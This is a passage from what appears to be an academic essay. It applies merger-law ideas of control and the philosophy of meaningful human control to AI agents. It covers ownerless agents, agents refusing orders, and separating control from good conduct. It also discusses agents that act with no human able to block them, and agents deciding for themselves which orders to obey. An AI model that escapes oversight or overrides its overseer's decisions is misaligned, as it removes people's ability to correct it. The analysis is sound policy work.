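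The proposal leaves a larger gap on human control, because it is meant to let agents do business without continuous human oversight. The owner makes one important strategic decision when she chooses the first AI manager, but the manager can then spend the A-corp's assets, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The owner would stay in control only if she could take the key back and knew enough to judge when she should. Otherwise she would be like an investor who can close a company but has no say in its policy. An A-corp would establish who owns a group of agents and whom their victims can sue, but not whether any human controls them.

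Some agents may have no traceable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the newsletter could keep running, and the tax authorities would not know whom to tax. For such software in the cloud, Fagan would give ownership to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it, and offer a bounty if nobody found this worthwhile. Someone would then become the owner by first taking control, whereas in merger law a buyer typically gains control by acquiring ownership.

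### Staff who can refuse

A company acts through people who can refuse an order, report it or resign. Shareholders who wanted a factory to dump toxic waste in a river would need managers and drivers willing to do it, and any of them might go to the police. An agent can refuse too, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face, but a controller who finds one copy that will comply can make many more of it.

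In some ways, the same features make agents easier to supervise than employees. An operator can give an agent the same request a thousand times to see how its answers vary, and can withdraw its access in the middle of a task, while a company could not do both with a purchasing manager.

An agent that never refuses removes a check on how its controller uses power, though it does not weaken that power. Merger law can ignore whether a controller's decisions are good partly because other people will object to the worst of them. A test for control of agents cannot rely on such objections.

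### Control and good control

A shareholder who makes a restaurant chain adopt an unpopular menu still controls the chain, at least until it goes bankrupt. Control under merger law does not depend on whether the shareholder's decisions are good. Customers, creditors and other branches of law deal with bad ones.

Meaningful human control is more ambiguous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system can be under such control and still pursue bad goals, but they deny that their tracking condition is morally neutral. Deciding which reasons a system should respond to requires taking a moral position. On Liu and Xu's reading, the system's design has to reflect the relevant principles, norms and values.

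*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) makes the condition more demanding by arguing that systems must track normative reasons, because theories of moral responsibility depend on them. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, while a motivating reason is what moves someone to act. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has only a motivating reason. People under manipulation still act on their beliefs and desires, but they are not in control because they fail to respond to the good reasons they have.

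Suppose a journalist flatters the research leader, and she orders her secretary to send the journalist an unpublished result that partly belongs to a colleague. The leader has a motivating reason to send it, but the colleague's claim is a normative reason not to. If the secretary refuses, the merger standard suggests that the leader does not control this decision. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the refusal could be a sign that the system tracks the reasons it should.

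Veluwenkamp also sees a difficulty in this position, because if a normative reason holds for everyone, tracking it does not put a system under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to a particular role. The research leader has to make time for her students because she supervises them, so the reason is hers. But this does not show that she has power over the secretary, which could honour all the duties of the research leader's role and still ignore her when she changed her mind.

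Sometimes the reasons do not settle a choice, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. For example, two equally deserving students might want the last supervision slot of the term. The secretary could pick either without ignoring any reason. But if it picked for the research leader, she would still lose the power to decide, and a standard based on power accounts for that loss.

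It seems best to make control and good control separate requirements. If good conduct were part of the definition of control, a firm that ordered its agent to defraud customers could argue that the agent was never under its control, because it answered to the wrong reasons. With separate requirements, a court could find that the firm was in control and misused it. They also lead to different remedies:

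| | The agent acts well | The agent acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can determine or block its important decisions** | The arrangement meets both requirements | The person is misusing control and should answer for it |
| **Nobody can** | The good conduct may not last, so someone needs to gain control | Someone needs to restrict the agent or switch it off |

Separating control from good conduct may lead people to assume that an agent "under human control" is safe. Chin and colleagues cite Nyholm's argument that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring evidence of both control and good conduct before an agent starts work, and by publishing the two results separately.

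Somebody also has to set the standard for good conduct, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people will set it differently. If the agent decides which orders are good enough to obey, its overseer keeps control only while it agrees with her. But an agent that obeys every order would carry out a fraudster's orders without objecting. A reasonable compromise is for lawmakers and developers to write a short list of orders that agents must openly refuse, with all other decisions left to the overseer. Company owners already face a similar limit, because they cannot lawfully order their staff to commit fraud, and they still control the company.
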